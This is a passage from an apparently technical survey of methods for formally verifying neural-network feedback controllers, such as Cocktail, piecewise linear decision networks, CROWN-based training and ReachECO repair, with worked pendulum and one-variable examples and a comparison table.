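For a network that has to keep a system moving, too small a constant is harmful. Consider again the one-variable system x′ = 1.1x + u, which is unsafe beyond 1 in either direction. To alternate between two states a distance d apart, the controller must swap them in one step. The dynamics alone stretch the distance to 1.1d, so the two actions have to differ by 2.1d. With a constant below 2.1 this is impossible, and every run that stays bounded eventually settles. A constant of 3.1 is enough for safe movement:

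u = −3.1x if x is between −0.45 and 0.45

u = −0.9 − 1.1x if x is larger

u = 0.9 − 1.1x if x is smaller.

Small states double and change sign at each step until the system alternates between 0.9 and −0.9. A moderate penalty on the constant would allow this controller, but a strong one would lead to a controller that brings the system to rest.

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from several existing controllers. It trains a network to weight their actions according to the state, then distils the mixture into a single network with a small Lipschitz constant. For an oscillator with two state variables and a bounded disturbance, the constant was 7.6, compared with 20.5 under ordinary distillation. Computing an invariant set, which proves safety for unlimited time, took 32 minutes instead of about 11 hours. The reward penalised leaving the safe region and using energy, and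 the plotted runs all come to rest near one point. The result is therefore little evidence about networks trained to keep a system moving.

#### Piecewise linear networks without a teacher

*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) trains a network with standard reinforcement learning on the original reward instead of using imitation. The method divides the state space into a grid of boxes. The network receives only the boundaries of the box that contains the current state and returns the coefficients of a linear controller for that box. After training, querying the network once per box gives all the linear controllers exactly, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network's layers.

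On a task with three state variables, verification took 3.3 seconds. Verisig 2.0, running on one processor core, took 1,443 seconds to check an ordinary network of four layers with 200 units each. The paper's headline speedup of 438 times comes from this comparison. Against Polar, a faster tool, the largest speedup was about 55 times. Tian and colleagues also verified 15 steps of a quadrotor with 12 state variables in under 18 minutes, whereas the other tools verified only two steps in two hours.

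The quadrotor's grid had just one box, so its controller used a single linear formula, with a constant term, for each of the three actions. Tian and colleagues started with one box and added more only if the controller fell short of a preset reward. A linear controller trained directly was therefore good enough for the quadrotor, their largest system, so it is again unclear whether a network is needed there.

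With more boxes, this kind of controller can also keep a system moving. For the slow pendulum, whose angular acceleration is η + u, dividing the angle into three strips is enough. Within 0.4 radians of upright, the controller applies −2η + 0.32ω, which enlarges the swing. In the two outer strips, it applies −2η − 0.5ω, which damps it. The pendulum ends up swinging by about 0.8 radians. Reinforcement learning could find such a controller by training on a reward for movement, without fitting it to a teacher. Tian and colleagues tested only tasks that require reaching a goal, in some cases while avoiding obstacles.

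### Verification during training

The methods so far make verification easier through the network's form or its slope. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, put the verifier's output into the training objective. Each training iteration goes as follows:

1. Enclose the states reachable at each time step in a box, starting from all allowed initial states.
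2. Compute a penalty from the boxes, which rises if they overlap an obstacle, lie far from the goal or have a large volume.
3. Change the network's weights in the direction that lowers the penalty.

The last step works because CROWN, the method that computes the boxes, gives their edges as differentiable functions of the weights.

The one-variable pendulum, η′ = 1.1η + 0.1u + w, shows how this guides training. Suppose the rod starts within 20° of upright, each gust moves it by up to 1° and the controller is u = −η. The next three intervals extend to 21°, 22° and 23°. With u = −1.1η, the third extends only to 22.4°, so a stronger correction lowers the penalty. With u = −2η, the intervals shrink to 19°, 18.1° and 17.3°. Each interval covers the worst sequence of gusts, which random rollouts rarely contain. Chaudhury and colleagues' own models also have uncertain starting states, but no later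 disturbances.

In one experiment, a neural network was trained to steer a vehicle with three state variables past two obstacles to a goal. None of the boxes bounding the vehicle's possible positions over 24 steps touched an obstacle, which proves that the vehicle avoids both obstacles at those steps. A linear controller with a constant term, trained in the same way, also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes overlapped one of them. The network was therefore easier to verify. A linear controller loses much of its advantage on this vehicle because the position depends on the sine and cosine of the heading, so the closed loop is nonlinear with either controller.

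Another comparison isolates the effect of the volume penalty. Two networks behaved almost identically, but the one trained with the larger penalty had much tighter boxes. A fast verifier may therefore be able to prove one network safe but not another that is equally safe.

The method also produced an invariant set for the vehicle. A further penalty discouraged the boxes from changing late in the run. The box at step 23 fell inside the box at step 22, so from then on the vehicle can never leave the step 22 box.

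This test can't succeed on the stepped pendulum. The pendulum's next angle is η + 0.01ω whatever the controller does, so a rod at the edge of the box with an outward velocity leaves the box at the next step. Any box that allows movement contains such a state, so a proof needs a shape that excludes these states, such as the ellipse used earlier for a linear controller. CROWN can compute polytopes with slanted sides, though Chaudhury and colleagues used boxes.

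Their largest system was a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, which avoided obstacles for 20 steps. They didn't train it for invariance. They warn that penalties don't guarantee a safe result, so the trained network still has to pass a final check. All the training signals came from the boxes, and the experiments included no separate reward that could conflict with safety.

### Bounding the network and a certificate together

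A designer may want to prove a trained network safe without changing it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with a general tool for bounding functions. The designer combines the controller, the dynamics and a candidate certificate into one function F, chosen so that the required condition holds wherever F is positive. The tool then tries to prove that F is positive throughout a box of states.

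The tool replaces every nonlinear operation with two linear functions, one below it and one above. These give a linear lower bound on F, and the smallest value of that bound over the box is easy to compute. If this value is positive, the condition holds in the whole box. Otherwise the tool cuts the box into smaller ones, where the linear bounds fit more closely, and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

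A network with a single ReLU unit shows why the linear bounds help. Let the system be x′ = 1.1x + u again, with

u = −0.2x − 0.8 ReLU(x).

The task is to show that the next state stays between −1 and 1 whenever the current one does. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two terms of the dynamics separately. The term 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1 and the action between −1 and 0.2, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −2.1 to 1.3 for the next state. This calculation ignores that a large x comes with a strongly negative action.

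Linear bounds keep this connection. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5x and at most 0.5x + 0.5. Substituting these bounds shows that the next state lies between 0.5x − 0.4 and 0.5x, and therefore between −0.9 and 0.5, which is enough for the proof. Splitting the interval at zero narrows the range to −0.9 to 0.1. The bounds are then exact, because ReLU(x) equals 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive.

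Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each side of a box into ten parts produces 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. The tool splits only where its bounds are inconclusive, which can avoid much of this work but is not guaranteed to.

Li and colleagues' basic stability example has two state variables, each between −2 and 2, and uses a Lyapunov function as the certificate. This function is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere, and its value falls with every step. The check covers a single step from every state in this range, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of steps, but a full proof must also show that the system stays within the range. The check requires a model of the dynamics, which can itself be a neural network.

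The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". When it falsifies a condition, it also returns a state that violates it, but this may only mean that the certificate is wrong. Li and colleagues describe methods that add such states to the training data and adjust the controller and certificate together. Chaudhury and colleagues object that it isn't obvious which states, or how many, to add at each iteration.

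### Repairing a controller where its proof fails

Retraining after a failed proof can introduce new failures elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) instead changes only the actions that prevent the proof from succeeding. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. The experiments use learned circuits of lookup tables, which gradient descent can train like ordinary networks.

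ReachECO computes the reachable states step by step. When some of them could become unsafe, it searches for other actions that would prevent this. If no action works, it goes back a step and searches there. For example, a car approaching another at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to avoid a collision. At 8 metres, no action can prevent a collision, so the repair has to change an earlier action.

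Several repairs may require different actions in the same cell. A solver searches for one action per cell that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller, and ReachECO then rechecks the repaired controller. If the reachable states at one step all lie within those of the step before, the proof holds for unlimited time.

In a cruise-control task with two state variables, the controller had to avoid the car ahead and keep its acceleration comfortable. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making the controllers safe didn't reduce performance in this task. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained ordinary networks for another 200,000 steps with a reward based on the safety requirement, but none of them was safe in every test run.

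A harder task was docking a spacecraft with four state variables. No entry in the 2025 closed-loop competition had verified the full starting region, even for 40 steps. Kresse and colleagues verified three controllers from a larger region until docking, which meant covering more than 850 steps. One of the controllers had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from that region before ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The whole process, including the proof, took just over an hour.

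Some patches may be unnecessary. In a third task, a car avoided its obstacles in 1,000 simulated runs, but ReachECO patched 39 cells before it could prove the car safe. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these cells held rare failures or whether the enclosures of the reachable states were too large. They also note that a very unsafe controller may need many patches and that they tested only systems with few state variables.

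For most groups, the table lists the largest system each verified with a neural or piecewise controller. For Wang and colleagues, it lists the oscillator instead because that proof has no time limit. It also includes the cruise-control task because that task has a comfort objective.

| Work | System | Time covered | Required model | Goal besides safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Car, 3 variables | 40 steps | Equations of motion | Reach a target |
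| Wang and colleagues | Oscillator, 2 variables | Unlimited | Equations and disturbance bounds | Save energy |
| Tian and colleagues | Quadrotor, 12 variables | 15 steps | Equations of motion | Reach a target |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Quadrotor, 6 variables | 20 steps | Differentiable equations | Reach a target |
| Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control, 2 variables | Unlimited | Equations and enclosures of their solutions | Comfort |
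| Kresse and colleagues | Docking, 4 variables | Until docked | Equations and enclosures of their solutions | Reach the docking point |

Wang and colleagues also verified a system with three variables, but only for 15 steps. Xiong and Jagannathan's linear controllers handled one helicopter model with 28 variables in about two seconds, using a linear model of the dynamics. Linear controllers therefore still have a computational advantage for large systems that a linear model describes well.

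### What remains of the objective problem

Proving the neural network safe directly avoids the error introduced by imitating it with a linear controller. The linear student's proof can't cover the controller that makes x alternate between 0.9 and −0.9, but the direct proof is short. Every next state lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant, even with gusts of up to 0.1. On the pendulum, a verifier can likewise account for the damping that a linear fit averages away, because the network still contains it.

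However, the certificate has to suit the movement. A pendulum that keeps swinging can't have a Lyapunov function that decreases towards rest. It can still have a barrier certificate, such as the polynomial that proved the two-piece swing safe, because that polynomial is lowest along the swing.

Conflicting rewards can still make the network unsafe. If it sends x to 1.1 and −1.1, no method can prove it safe, and a good verifier will find the violation at the first step. A network that stays just inside the limits is also hard to verify. If it alternates between 0.99 and −0.99, gusts and approximation errors can total at most 0.01 before the proof that x stays between −1 and 1 fails. Rewarding larger or faster movement tends to reduce this margin.

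Repair could restore some of this margin by changing the network's actions near the limits. But the reward that adds the pendulum's speed doesn't discourage the network from exceeding the velocity limit, so repair might have to change its actions throughout the swing. The repaired controller would then receive less reward for movement, and changing the reward might work better than repair.

None of the experiments in the table rewards a system for staying in motion. Their goals are to reach a place, save energy or drive comfortably, and a system can meet all of these by settling down. Manganaris and colleagues describe temporal logic, a language for stating requirements over time, which could express the missing goal precisely. For the pendulum, the requirement would be that it always stays within its limits and, from any moment on, eventually moves left and eventually moves right. Proving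 this would show that the pendulum keeps moving as well as that it stays safe.

Xiong and Jagannathan's test did not show whether the movement-trained networks were themselves safe. Direct verification could answer this for every allowed starting state, which simulation can't. But if the verifier returned "unknown", the question would remain open and the designer would have no backup controller. A verified linear controller provides that backup however the network behaves.
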